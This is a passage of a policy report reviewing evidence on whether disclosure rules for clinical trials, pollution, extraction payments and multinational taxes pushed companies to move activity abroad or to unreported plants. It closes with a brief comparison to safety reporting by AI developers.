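### Inspecting foreign sites

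Another concern is that the FDA inspects foreign sites less often than domestic ones. Posted results are useful only if researchers recorded them honestly, which inspectors can check against patients' records. Schulman said that the FDA "simply wasn't designed" to oversee so many trials abroad. Companies completed trials at nearly 6,500 foreign sites in the year to September 2008. The Rheumatologist cites a 2010 report by the US health department's inspector general on the agency's difficulties in monitoring and inspecting foreign trials.

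The FDA also relies on companies' assurances. Under one procedure for exporting trial drugs, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the exporter to certify that the foreign trial will follow the agency's rules for such studies. The certificate gives the FDA grounds to act against a company that breaks its promise, but it is not evidence of how the trial was actually run.

Even an honest foreign trial may be less informative for Americans. Glickman warned that genetic differences and unequal access to health care could change how well a drug works. He also objected to companies testing drugs in countries where they did not plan to sell them.

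However, a company that wants to sell its drug in the United States must also submit its foreign trials to the FDA, although Cunningham and colleagues note that nothing requires it to make the data public at that stage. In 2007, more than 60 percent of the pivotal studies that companies submitted to the FDA's drug centre included data from at least one foreign site.

The FDA has leverage over foreign trials because companies need its approval, but only when a company applies. If a drug fails in a trial in Poland and the company abandons it, the FDA may never see the result, and a competitor may give patients a similar drug without knowing about the failure.

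### Did disclosure contribute?

The law exempts phase I trials from reporting, so they allow a rough test. If sponsors were moving trials abroad to avoid reporting, phase II and III trials should have moved more than phase I trials. Drain and colleagues give the share of sites in low- and middle-income countries for each phase.

| Trial phase | 2006 | 2012 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
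| Phase I, exempt from the law | 5% | 7% | +2 |
| Phase II | 9% | 14% | +5 |
| Phase III | 16% | 19% | +3 |

Subtracting the phase I change leaves three percentage points for phase II and one for phase III. These small differences may have nothing to do with reporting rules, since later-phase trials need more patients and so gain more from recruiting abroad. The comparison also misses any trials that moved from the United States to other rich countries.

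Other kinds of regulation may influence where trials take place. *Clinical trials are moving to countries with fewer data protections* (Yom-Tov and Ofran, 2022) examines the period after Europe's privacy law took effect in May 2018. Company-funded trials increased by 18 percent in countries without similar protections and did not change in countries with them. But this is a before-and-after comparison, and trials in countries without such protections may have been increasing for other reasons, as they were in China. Privacy laws also affect how researchers handle patients' data throughout a trial, which is a heavier burden than posting a summary at the end.

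Disclosure rules were probably a minor reason at most that trials moved abroad. The evidence is strongest for faster recruitment and local expertise as causes, while low costs seem to matter less than people often assume. Slow approval and ethics review in the United States are also plausible causes, but the evidence for them is mostly the opinion of people in the field.

Neither Hsu and colleagues nor Cunningham and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of reporting rules on where trials are held. The 2017 regulation would allow a better test, because a company can escape it by moving a trial abroad only if the drug is made outside the United States. If disclosure drives trials abroad, trials of foreign-made drugs should have moved abroad faster after 2017 than trials of American-made drugs, and phase I trials should show no such difference.

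## Pollution reporting in the United States

Factories are much harder to move than clinical trials, but companies can avoid reporting their pollution in other ways. American factories have had to report releases of toxic chemicals since 1987, and large emitters have had to report greenhouse gases since 2010. Researchers have found little evidence that either requirement moved production abroad. There is some evidence that power companies shifted emissions to plants too small to have to report, and stronger evidence that companies under public pressure sold polluting plants to owners under less pressure.

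### The Toxics Release Inventory

In 1984, toxic gas from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people living nearby. Many Americans began to worry about their local factories, and in 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. The act created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs.

A plant has to report if it has at least ten full-time employees, belongs to a listed industry (at first only manufacturing) and makes or uses more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical. For most chemicals the threshold is 25,000 pounds a year if the plant makes or processes the chemical, and 10,000 pounds if it uses the chemical in some other way, such as to clean machinery. The list of chemicals grew from more than 300 in 1987 to more than 600 by 1995.

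The 1986 act requires a plant to report how much of each listed chemical it releases but does not require it to release less, although other laws may limit some of the same releases. The reporting thresholds are based on how much of a chemical the plant handles rather than how much it releases, so installing filters does not end the duty to report. A plant can end that duty by switching to an unlisted chemical or by shrinking to fewer than ten employees.

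Releases reported to the Toxics Release Inventory fell by more than 45 percent between 1988 and 1994, and the EPA presented the inventory as a great success. But Bui (2005) points out in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* that nobody had tracked these releases nationally before 1987. Researchers therefore cannot compare pollution before and after the reporting requirement began, and have had to look for its effects less directly.

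### Share prices and later cuts

The EPA published the first figures in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that newspapers were more likely to write about companies that had reported more pollution. The shares of reporting companies also did worse than expected on the day the figures came out, and the average company lost $4.1 million in market value.

Konar and Cohen (1997) found in *Information as Regulation* that the companies whose share prices fell most on the day the pollution data were published later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Supporters of disclosure hope it will work this way.

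However, Bui found a statistical flaw in the share price studies. The EPA released every company's figures on the same day, but the usual method assumes that the companies' share prices move independently once researchers have adjusted for the overall market. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 companies' shares fall by an average of 0.5 percent, and that a single company's return typically differs from its expected value by 2 percent. If the returns are independent, the average typically differs by only 2 ÷ √100 = 0.2 percent, so a fall of 0.5 percent is probably not chance. But some news affects most heavy industry at once. If that gives the returns a correlation of just 0.1, the average typically differs by 2 × √((1 + 99 × 0.1) ÷ 100) = 0.66 percent, and the same fall could easily be chance.

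When Bui corrected for this problem, there was virtually no significant evidence that publication affected the shares of petroleum companies. This makes the results of the earlier studies less certain but does not refute them, since they covered many more industries. Konar and Cohen's finding also has another possible explanation. The companies whose shares fell most may have had the most wasteful plants, where emissions were cheapest to cut regardless of what happened to the shares.

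Bui's study of refineries suggests that other rules caused much of the drop in toxic releases. Refineries became substantially cleaner after 1987, and they did not achieve this by switching to unlisted substances or changing what they produced. Their toxic releases fell as they spent more on controlling ordinary air pollutants such as sulphur dioxide, which the government already limited, and the equipment for this often catches toxic pollutants too. Refineries also released less, relative to their size, in states with their own targets for toxic pollution. Bui concludes that the inventory probably worked mainly by giving state and local governments figures they could use to regulate.

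Cohen (2001), in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment*, is more confident that the inventory made companies cut pollution, but accepts that nobody fully understands how. Cohen cites evidence that releases fell more in states where environmental groups had more members. These explanations are compatible, since activists can press a state government as well as a company.

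### Cuts that existed only on paper

Some of the reported decline in air emissions probably never happened. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared plants' reported emissions with chemical concentrations measured by EPA monitors. Plants reported large drops, but the monitors did not always show similar ones.

A mismatch does not prove that a plant misreported, because monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and small businesses that do not have to report. The air could therefore stay dirty even after a factory cuts its emissions. De Marchi and Hamilton added a second test, based on the first digit of each reported number. Many large collections of figures follow Benford's law, under which the share of numbers beginning with the digit *d* is about log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*). About 30 percent begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9. Made-up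 numbers tend not to fit this pattern. The monitor readings followed a similar pattern, but the figures that plants reported for lead and nitric acid did not, which suggests that the plants were not estimating these two heavily regulated chemicals accurately.

The digit test cannot catch every error. If every plant halved its true figure, the reports would still follow Benford's law, because multiplying all the numbers by a constant leaves the pattern unchanged. A failed test also doesn't show that anyone lied, since crude estimates and rounding can distort the digits too. Lead reports seem to have become more accurate over time, according to *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014), which used a similar method.

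Careless reporting was also a problem. Bui found many errors in the database, including plants whose reported total releases were smaller than the sum of their releases to air, water and land. Researchers widely regard the first year's data as unreliable. The EPA checked the quality of reports from only about 50 plants at a time, and companies kept revising old figures. Plants could also report lower releases by changing how they estimated them, so nobody knows how much of the 45 percent fall was real.

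Even accurate totals can mislead people about danger, because a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another. Cohen gives the hypothetical example of a company that releases a little of a cancer-causing chemical and a lot of a gas that damages the ozone layer. If the law makes the company publish only its releases of the cancer-causing chemical, it may spend its limited budget reducing those and postpone cutting the gas, even though cutting the gas would do more good.

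Companies also had reasons other than embarrassment to dislike the reports. An official at one company told Cohen about trying to work out its production process from public records of its emissions and permits, and getting within a few percentage points of the truth. A competitor could presumably have done the same.

### The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program

In December 2007 Congress funded a similar reporting system for greenhouse gases, mainly to prepare for possible limits or prices on emissions. Those limits did not follow, but the reporting requirement took effect in January 2010. Like the toxics inventory, the programme sets no limit on emissions.

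Most kinds of facility must report if they emit at least 25,000 tonnes a year of carbon dioxide equivalent, which converts other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. The threshold is roughly what 2,200 homes emit through their energy use in a year. About 8,000 facilities report, and they produce around half of American greenhouse gas emissions. A facility can stop reporting if it stays below 25,000 tonnes for five years in a row, or below 15,000 for three.

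The EPA runs electronic checks on the reports and can question facilities about odd figures, but no third party has to verify them. The maximum penalty was $37,500 a day. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) reports that the agency had taken no enforcement action over the programme by 2023.

Tomar also tested whether publication made industrial facilities cut their emissions. American facilities had to measure their emissions from 2010, but the EPA first published the data in January 2012, so two years of figures predate publication. Tomar compared these facilities from 2010 to 2013 with Canadian ones, which had been publishing their emissions since 2004. The analysis controlled for permanent differences between facilities and for changes affecting a whole industry in a given year. It excluded power plants, which already had to report in detail, and facilities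 in California, which regulates the environment more strictly than other states.

After publication, American facilities' emissions fell by 7.9 percent relative to Canadian ones. The two groups' emissions had moved together from 2010 to 2011, which supports the comparison. Tomar found no significant fall when facilities began measuring their emissions and reporting them privately to the EPA. That result is less certain because it relies on estimates of 2008 and 2009 emissions, when most facilities did not report. But it suggests that facilities responded to publication and not simply to learning how much they emitted.

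Tomar argues that publication let managers compare their facilities with competitors'. A cement producer, for example, could see that a rival burned less fuel for each tonne of cement and try to catch up. Emissions became more similar within each industry, and the largest cuts came from facilities whose owners often looked up their competitors' financial filings. Facilities also cut more in states whose senators favoured action on climate change, perhaps because managers feared new laws. Unlike Hamilton, Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors.

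### Did companies move their emissions abroad?

A company could also have reduced its reported emissions by moving production abroad, where the American duty would not apply. Tomar tested this by separating out industries that cannot easily move, such as cement, glass and mining. If companies were leaving, reported emissions should have fallen most in the more mobile industries, but the falls were concentrated in those that are hard to move.

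Facilities also did not simply produce less. Few of them publish their output, so Tomar used other pollutants as a rough measure of it. A paper mill, for instance, gives off certain chemicals when it turns wood chips into pulp, and the amount depends on how much paper it makes rather than how efficiently it burns fuel. By this measure, carbon dioxide per unit of output fell by about 7 percent, although the estimate is no longer statistically significant with the full set of controls. Companies also increased their investment relative to Canadian companies, which fits with real improvements to equipment.

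This is fairly good evidence against relocation abroad, but the test would not detect production that moved to a smaller plant in the same country. Facilities that eventually dropped out of the programme reduced their emissions by 33.2 percent. Some were probably closing or becoming much cleaner. Others may have moved production to plants below the threshold, and the programme's data are not enough to tell these cases apart.

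### Power companies and plants below the threshold

Power plants allow a better test, because the government already collected emissions data from small plants as well as large ones. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) uses these data to follow 2,055 plants that burned coal, oil or gas between 2004 and 2018. The earlier figures were public but hard to find and compare, so the study measures the effect of making emissions data more prominent rather than revealing them for the first time.

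Plants in the reporting programme reduced their carbon dioxide emissions per megawatt-hour of electricity by 7.1 percent relative to plants outside it. Estimates from other versions of the analysis ranged from about 4 to 10 percent. The fall was larger among plants owned by companies in the S&P 500 share index, which suggests that shareholders had an influence. Coal and oil plants in the programme were also more likely to switch fuels. Gas became cheap in these years, which would have encouraged switching anyway, but it became cheap for plants outside the programme too.

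The result changed when Yang and colleagues combined emissions from all the plants each company owned. Companies with at least one reporting plant did not significantly reduce their average emissions per megawatt-hour. At their non-reporting plants, the rate rose by 25 to 56 percent compared with similar plants whose owners had no reporting plants. Yang and colleagues conclude that companies were moving emissions to plants that did not report them.

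In an invented example, a company owns two power plants that can each burn a dirty fuel, which emits 1 tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, or a clean one, which emits 0.5. Plant A generates 40,000 megawatt-hours a year, half from each fuel. Plant B generates 20,000, all from the clean fuel, and is too small to have to report its emissions. The company then starts swapping fuel between the plants without changing how much electricity each generates.

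| Dirty generation moved from A to B | Plant A, reporting | Plant B, not reporting | Company total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes | 40,000 tonnes |
| 8,000 megawatt-hours | 26,000 tonnes | 14,000 tonnes | 40,000 tonnes |
| 20,000 megawatt-hours | 20,000 tonnes | 20,000 tonnes | 40,000 tonnes |

After the smaller swap, reported emissions fall by 13 percent. Plant A looks cleaner, but Plant B's emissions per megawatt-hour rise by 40 percent and the company's total stays the same. Yang and colleagues describe this pattern. After the larger swap, both plants are below 25,000 tonnes. If nothing changes for five years, Plant A can normally stop reporting, and none of the company's 40,000 tonnes is then reported. Power plants in certain other federal programmes, such as the one on acid rain, could not avoid reporting in this way because they had to report regardless of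 size.

The evidence that companies did this is weaker than it looks from the headline figures. Only about 7 percent of the company observations come from companies with no reporting plants, so the comparison group is very small. The lower estimate of the rise at non-reporting plants, 25 percent, is only marginally significant. The estimates for whole companies are also imprecise. The one that best allows for permanent differences between companies is compatible with anything from a 7 percent fall in the emission rate to a 24 percent rise.

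Power companies may well have shifted some emissions to small plants, but those plants could not have absorbed most of the reductions at the large ones. The average plant in the sample generated about 1.3 million megawatt-hours a year, which produces roughly 1.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide at the average emission rate. Seven percent of that is about 86,000 tonnes. Three non-reporting plants that each stayed under 25,000 tonnes could not emit that much in total, and the average company owned only one or two such plants.

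Yang and colleagues checked whether shifting had distorted their main result, since it would have made the comparison plants dirtier and exaggerated the improvement at the reporting plants. When they removed the non-reporting plants that belonged to reporting companies, the estimated fall was 6.4 percent instead of 7.1 percent, so most of the improvement was real. The journal version by Yang, Muller and Liang keeps both main conclusions, that reporting plants became cleaner but their companies as a whole did not.

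Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues also studied companies in the programme and found that they reduced their emissions relative to the size of their business more than other companies did, but not their total emissions. The result for total emissions is disappointing, as Yang's was. But if the companies had only moved emissions between their own plants, their emissions relative to their size would not have fallen.

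Yang and colleagues recommend reporting rules without thresholds. Adding up emissions across all of a company's plants would also help, since shifting emissions from one plant to another would not change the total.

### The plan to end the programme

Manufacturers initially opposed the greenhouse gas programme. The EPA received 766 letters about its proposed rules for burning fuel, none of them from investors. Most came from manufacturers who called the requirements excessive. Tomar notes that they worried about cost and revealing commercial secrets.

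In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end greenhouse gas reporting permanently for 46 categories of emitter, which would abolish most of the programme. These facilities would not report on any year after 2024, according to an EPA fact sheet (2026). Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* describes numerous industry comments in favour of keeping at least part of the programme.

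Industry support for greenhouse gas reporting had limits. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) reports that the oil and gas industry tried to weaken the rules on reporting methane while saving the wider system, which it relies on. Methane reports could cost these companies money as well as bring bad publicity, because Congress had created a charge on methane emissions. In July 2025, it postponed the charge until 2034. When a government taxes reported emissions, a company may want to report less simply to pay less.

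The repeal has moved slowly. In February 2026 the EPA postponed the deadline for reports on 2025 emissions from 31 March to 30 October. Its final rule, *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026), left the rest of the proposal for later. *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (Chemnick, 2026) reported that the agency expected to finish the repeal by October. In early September the agency was still preparing to finish it, and the research group EDGI had saved a copy of the existing data, according to SEJ's *EDGI Spares Soon-Hidden Climate Data* (2026).

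Several states have been expanding their own reporting rules, which could replace some of the lost information. But a company could escape one state's rules by moving production to a state without them. State rules may also do less to reduce emissions. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study that found no improvement at power plants covered by state reporting programmes.

### Selling the plant

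A company can also remove a polluting plant from its own record by selling it. Cohen suggested in 2001 that a company near the top of the toxic release rankings might turn a dirty subsidiary into an independent supplier. The company could then keep buying the same goods while the supplier reported the pollution.

In *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025) used the Toxics Release Inventory to track pollution after 888 sales of polluting plants between 2000 and 2020. Pollution changed no differently at the sold plants than at plants that stayed with their owners. The buyers and sellers did not clean up their other plants either, so the sales did not reduce pollution overall.

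Companies were most likely to sell their dirtiest plants. They were also nearly twice as likely as usual to sell a polluting plant after a publicised environmental incident, such as a fine or criticism over emissions. Such incidents had no effect on sales of plants that released no toxic chemicals, so the companies were probably not selling just to raise cash.

The buyers faced less scrutiny than the sellers. They were 7.9 percentage points more likely to be private companies and 5.1 points less likely to have an environmental, social and governance (ESG) rating, which many investors use to judge companies' conduct. They were not especially close to bankruptcy, so the sellers do not seem to have been selling plants to companies that could not pay for a clean-up. Many buyers were already the sellers' suppliers, customers or joint-venture partners, and new business ties often followed the sale.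 A seller could therefore sell a plant and still have access to its products.

Sellers benefited from these deals. Their ESG ratings improved, even though the change of ownership left the air and water no cleaner. Duchin and colleagues found that sellers also talked more about their environmental policies in calls with investors. The EPA took enforcement action against sellers less often, partly because a company with fewer polluting plants has fewer chances to break pollution rules.

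These sales are not good evidence that the duty to report drove plants away. The duty applied throughout the period, so the study has no comparison with years or places without it, and the sales followed publicised incidents rather than new reporting rules. A plant's new owner also has to file the same reports, which is how Duchin and colleagues could see that pollution had not fallen. The public kept the information but could no longer use it as easily to pressure a well-known company.

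Adding up emissions by company would stop a power company from hiding emissions in its own small plants, but it would make selling a dirty plant more attractive, because the seller's total would fall immediately. Publishing figures for each plant alongside the company total would let people see both the emissions from small plants and the effect of selling a plant.

### How carbon prices differ

Companies have a much stronger reason to move away from a carbon price than from a duty to report. Since 2013, California's cap-and-trade system has required large emitters to hold a permit, which they can buy or sell, for each tonne of greenhouse gas they emit. At a hypothetical price of $20 a tonne, a company that moves production to Nevada saves $1 million a year if that production emits 50,000 tonnes annually, whether or not anyone cares about its pollution. It must still file federal greenhouse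 gas reports, because the same duty applies in Nevada.

In *Real Effects of Climate Policy* (2022), Bartram, Hou and Kim found that companies short of finance responded to California's permit system by shifting emissions and output to similar, underused plants that they owned in other states. Companies with easier access to money did not. The shift and its motive are clearer here than in any study of pollution reporting, because the permits put a price on each tonne emitted in California but not elsewhere. Even so, companies mostly used plants they already had, which is a much smaller step than building new ones in a pollution haven.

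The evidence that reporting duties led polluters to move between places is weak. Tomar's comparison of mobile and immobile industries suggests they didn't, and the federal rules gave companies no reason to prefer one state to another. Movement between plants is more plausible because the 25,000-tonne threshold let companies avoid reporting without relocating, but the evidence comes from a single industry and the amounts were probably modest. Movement between owners is the best documented, and in those cases the reports continued under the new owner's name.

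## Payment and tax reports that cover a company's operations abroad

Two financial reporting duties cover a company's operations in every country, unlike pollution reports, which are tied to a factory's location. Oil, gas and mining companies based in Europe or Canada must publish what they pay to foreign governments, and large multinationals must tell tax authorities how much profit they make in each country. The tax reports led companies to close some subsidiaries in tax havens. Companies that had to publish their payments seem to have lost business to rivals that did not.

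Researchers can also test the effects of these rules more cleanly than those of most others. Governments introduced the payment reports in different years, so researchers can compare companies that already had to report with companies that did not. The tax reports apply only to groups with revenue above 750 million euros, and a group just above that threshold should closely resemble one just below it. *The Impact of Country-by-Country Reporting on Corporate Tax Avoidance* (Hugger, 2019) reports that no related reform used the same threshold in the years to 2018.

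### What oil and mining companies must publish

Extraction payment disclosure rules require companies to publish a yearly report of their payments to governments, broken down by government body, project and type, such as taxes, royalties and licence fees. Norway began requiring these reports in 2014 and Britain, France and Canada in 2015, with the other European countries following by 2017. Campaigners suspected that companies were underpaying poor countries, either by bribing officials or through legal but aggressive avoidance. Figures for each project make a suspiciously low royalty easier to spot.

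To get payment figures from before and after the rule, Rauter used reports that 13 host countries publish under a voluntary transparency scheme. The study compares companies that had to disclose with others that extract the same kind of resource in the same country in the same year, so a fall in the oil price or a new Ghanaian tax should affect both groups. After the duty began, the disclosing companies' payments rose by about 12 percent relative to those of the others.

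The 28 percent fall in investment comes from a similar comparison. The average company invested 2.8 percent of its assets a year in each host country, and the duty lowered this by 0.8 percentage points. Countries that adopt such rules may differ from those that don't, so Rauter also compared companies within the same home country, where the duty began at different times depending on each company's financial year. In this comparison, investment fell by only about 12 percent of the average. The smaller fall may be partly because this test counts a company's investment everywhere, including at home.

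### Why the companies responded

Reputation seems to have affected how companies responded to the rule. Before it took effect, nine large campaign groups, including Global Witness and Greenpeace, had publicly accused some of the companies of exploitation. The accused companies raised their payments by roughly 20 percent, while the others raised theirs by about 5 percent, which could be due to chance. The accused companies also cut investment more than the others did. Payments rose most in very corrupt host countries and among companies that paid largely in royalties and fees, which officials can lower in return for a bribe.

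Rauter could not observe bribes. Some companies may have stopped paying them, while others may never have paid any but feared looking exploitative. Either way, publication worked partly because campaigners were ready to use the figures. Global Witness wrote a handbook on how to find missing money in the reports.

### How rivals gained without anyone moving

A hypothetical auction shows how a company can lose business to a rival that does not have to report. A European company could earn $100 million from an oil field, before paying for the licence, and a less efficient rival could earn $95 million. Disclosure would cost either company $8 million, mostly in higher payments to the host government.

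| Who must report | Value to the European company | Value to the rival | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $100 million | $95 million | European company |
| Only the European company | $92 million | $95 million | Rival |
| Both | $92 million | $87 million | European company |

If only the European company has to report, it loses the field to a less efficient driller, even though neither company has relocated. If both had to report, the more efficient company would keep its advantage. Rauter similarly attributes the harm to the rule's uneven coverage rather than to disclosure itself.

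The evidence from oil and mining fits this example. Disclosing companies cut their investment, while companies with no duty to disclose increased theirs. Rauter found no sign that disclosing companies had shifted the money to other countries. In 36 African licence auctions, disclosing companies became less likely to bid, but the total number of bids held steady, so other companies probably took their place.

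The size of this effect is doubtful. The disclosing companies' chance of bidding fell by an estimated 10 percentage points, although the average chance was only 5.4 percent. That is possible only if they had bid much more often than average before the rule. They also won fewer licences afterwards, but this result was significant only at the 10 percent level.

The productivity evidence is weaker still. Before the rule, the companies it would cover extracted more oil or gas per well than other companies did. After the rule, when companies it did not cover took over part of an African field, output per well fell by about 3.5 percent compared with takeovers by covered companies. But the wells were in only four countries, and only about 1 percent of the 2,332 quarterly observations came from fields that a company not covered by the rule had entered.

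Host countries therefore received higher payments from disclosing companies but lost some of those companies' investment. Rauter's method cannot show whether the countries were better off overall.

Companies that had to report complained about the rule, but one of them, the French oil company Total, urged the American financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in 2020 to put the same duty on American companies. This resembles the lobbying in the California effect. According to the campaign group EarthRights, Exxon, Chevron and Conoco have since published their payments for each project for the first time. If Rauter is right, these disclosures should reduce the business that European companies lose.

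Some people dispute that the rules hurt European and Canadian companies. Radical Compliance's *SEC*, a blog post on the American rule, quotes SEC commissioner Allison Herren Lee as saying that "significant compliance costs and anti-competitive effects simply have not arisen" abroad. Lee was relying on comments from people who had studied years of foreign disclosures. Compliance costs can indeed be small, since a company's compliance budget does not include the licences it never bids for. But Lee's claim about competition conflicts with Rauter's comparison of companies, which is better evidence than a general impression from the reports.

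### Tax reports for large multinationals

Multinationals can cut their taxes by shifting profits to tax havens, which have very low taxes and often strict secrecy. For example, a German subsidiary might pay a sister company in Bermuda a large fee to use a patent. In the past, German tax officials could see the subsidiary's low profits, but often couldn't see how much the group earned in Bermuda.

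Country-by-country reporting, which began in 2016, was meant to fix this. A group reports its revenue, profit, tax paid, staff and physical assets for each country, and lists its subsidiaries. The parent company files the report with its own tax authority, which shares it confidentially with others. If the parent's home country has no such rule, a European country can make a local subsidiary file instead. A group with European subsidiaries therefore gains little by moving its headquarters.

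The reports modestly raised companies' effective tax rates, meaning tax as a share of profit. Joshi (2020), in *Does Private Country-by-Country Reporting Deter Tax Avoidance and Income Shifting?*, found a rise of 1 to 2 percentage points. Hugger found a rise of about one point but no increase in total tax payments, perhaps because the affected companies grew more slowly.

Researchers also learned more about tax avoidance because governments released combined figures from the companies' confidential reports. Garcia-Bernardo and Janský (2021) used these figures in *Profit Shifting of Multinational Corporations Worldwide* to estimate that multinationals shifted over $850 billion of profits in 2017.

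### Leaving tax havens for low-tax Europe

De Simone and Olbert (2021), in *Real Effects of Private Country-by-Country Disclosure*, compared groups just above and just below the 750 million euro threshold. Those just above it closed between 18 and 30 percent of their tax haven subsidiaries. The average group in their wider sample had only about two such subsidiaries, so this is roughly one closure for every two groups. Groups also closed subsidiaries elsewhere, and some of these were probably already obsolete.

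At the same time, groups above the line invested more in six European countries with favourable tax rules: Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Malta, Cyprus and Switzerland. Compared with subsidiaries of smaller groups, their subsidiaries there increased yearly investment in physical assets by about 2 percent of total assets, and their wage bills grew 5 percentage points faster. The groups' total investment did not change detectably, so they probably moved the extra investment from other countries.

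The reports gave companies a reason to move jobs to the countries where they report their profits. Suppose a group reports 200 million euros of profit in Ireland and has ten employees there. That is 20 million euros per employee, which would make a tax inspector suspicious. If the group moves 190 jobs from Paris to Dublin, the figure drops to 1 million euros and the Irish profits look much more plausible, even though the group has kept its tax arrangements.

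Many European countries charge an exit tax when a company moves assets abroad, and the increase in physical investment appeared only among corporate groups with less exposure to these taxes. This is good evidence that a disclosure rule can cause relocation, although the companies were moving to make their reports look better rather than to stop reporting. ZEW warned in *Country-By-Country Reporting Makes Both Tax Havens and High-Tax Countries Less Attractive* that this could increase tax competition within Europe.

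High-tax countries may have lost in another way. Doeleman, Langenmayr and Schindler (2026) point out in *Could Country-by-Country Reporting Increase Profit Shifting?* that the reports show how much profit a group has in havens but not where that profit came from. In an invented example, a group shifts 60 million euros to a zero-tax haven from a country with a 30 percent tax rate and another 60 million from a country with a 10 percent rate. The group saves 18 + 6 = 24 million euros in tax.

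Tax officials can now see the 120 million in the haven, so the group cuts it to 80 million. It takes all 80 million from the high-tax country, where each euro shifted saves the most tax, and still saves 24 million. Total profit shifting falls by a third, but the high-tax country loses 6 million euros more in tax than before.

Doeleman and colleagues found this pattern in data on more than 45,000 subsidiaries. Reported profitability fell in havens and high-tax countries and rose in low-tax countries. They estimate that Germany lost about 1.8 percent of the tax it had collected from the affected subsidiaries. Hugger used a much smaller sample and found the opposite for high-tax countries, so the result for those countries is not settled.

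The reports seem to have changed little for American multinationals. Doeleman and colleagues cite a study that found no significant effect on those companies' profit shifting or real activity. American tax officials already had much of the information, and they shared the new reports with fewer countries than other governments did.

### Staying below 750 million euros

Some companies avoided the duty by keeping their reported revenue under the threshold. Before the rule, an average of 235 companies a year in Hugger's sample had revenue within 10 percent below the threshold, and about 30 more did afterwards. The published version, *Regulatory avoidance responses to private Country-by-Country Reporting* (Hugger, 2024), found a stronger response among private companies and those that avoided tax more aggressively, which are companies tax officials would most like to know more about.

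The numbers are small, however. Hugger's data cover about half of the groups near the threshold, so the true figure may be about 60 companies, compared with roughly 7,000 that report. The number just above the threshold also rose by about 8 percent, so ordinary growth may explain some of the crowding below it. Hugger suspects that some of the companies just above it had tried to stay below and failed.

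### When losing business to rivals is a good thing

Large companies lost sales as well as tax savings. *Tax Compliance of Multinationals and Industry Concentration in the European Union* (Bajgar, Janský and Tuinsma, 2025) found that groups above the threshold lost about 5 percent of their sales relative to smaller groups in the same countries and industries. The four largest companies' share of sales fell by 2 percentage points in industries whose leading companies had to report.

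They see this as a gain for competition. A multinational that buys parts from its own haven subsidiary at an inflated price saves tax on every part, so it can sell its products more cheaply than an equally efficient local company. When the reports make this riskier, the multinational has to raise its prices and the local company wins back customers. Large and small groups may also have grown at different rates for other reasons, but the sales gap opened gradually after 2016, which is consistent with an effect of the reports.

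The oil companies' losses look more harmful because those companies seem to have been better at drilling. When a disclosure rule shifts business to rivals, the harm therefore depends partly on why the companies that must report were winning that business before.

### Private and public reports

European banks have had to publish country-by-country figures since 2014, but insurers did not have to for another ten years. *Banks' tax disclosure, financial secrecy, and tax haven heterogeneity* (Eberhartinger, Speitmann and Sureth-Sloane, 2025) compares 31 banks with 29 insurers and finds that the banks cut their tax haven subsidiaries by about a third relative to the insurers.

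The banks withdrew mainly from very small havens with little real economic activity and from countries that combined low taxes with financial secrecy. They did not significantly reduce their presence in larger havens, where a subsidiary is easier to justify. Two earlier studies of banks found no fall in haven use. Banks already had to list their subsidiaries, so the new reports mainly added their profits and number of employees in each country.

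The European Union agreed in 2021 to make other large multinationals publish similar figures, and some 6,000 were due to do so by the end of 2026. In *Anticipatory Effects of Corporate Tax Shaming*, Soffe and Incerti (2026) examined whether listed European companies started paying more tax before they had to publish. They found no overall effect on tax rates up to 2023, but rates rose by 5 to 8 percentage points in energy, utilities and property, industries that were getting more critical press coverage. Soffe and Incerti suspect these companies wanted their tax rates to look respectable before the first reports came out.

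Large banks, which were exempt from the new rule because an older one already covered them, cut their tax rates by more than 7 percentage points. Campaigners had shifted their attention to other industries, and Transparency International's website on banks' taxes now leads to a gaming platform. The banks were still publishing reports under the older rule, so the loss of attention may have mattered more than any change in what they disclosed.

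A global minimum tax, also agreed in 2021, applies to companies above the same 750 million euro threshold and could have affected these results. It cannot easily explain why the banks' rates fell, since it covers banks too.

Confidential reports raised tax rates slightly on average, while the prospect of publication did so only where companies expected criticism. The comparison is imperfect because tax officials had already received the confidential reports for years when the public rule was announced. Still, tax officials can demand money without press coverage. Many of the countries that host oil companies have weaker tax authorities, which may be why publicity made more difference there.

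### How closely this resembles safety reporting

Payments are easier to check than most safety information. When an oil company pays a royalty, the government that receives it has its own record, and Rauter relied on such records. A company that has a near miss may hold the only record of it, as Uber did with most of its test drivers' takeovers. Companies can therefore hide more in safety reports, and a rule that worked for royalties could work less well for accidents.

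Embarrassingly low payments are also easier to fix than an embarrassing safety record, because a company can just pay more but may need years to fix its product. In the meantime, a company with a poor safety record has a stronger reason to define incidents narrowly or stop the activity.

The loss of business to rivals probably applies better to AI, because it depends on the cost of disclosure rather than on what the reports contain. An AI developer outside American and European rules could gain customers in the same way. However, an oil licence usually excludes other companies from the field, so a disclosing company that drops out leaves the whole field to a rival, whereas a software customer can use several suppliers. A rule that covers everyone who sells in a market would also leave fewer rivals outside it.

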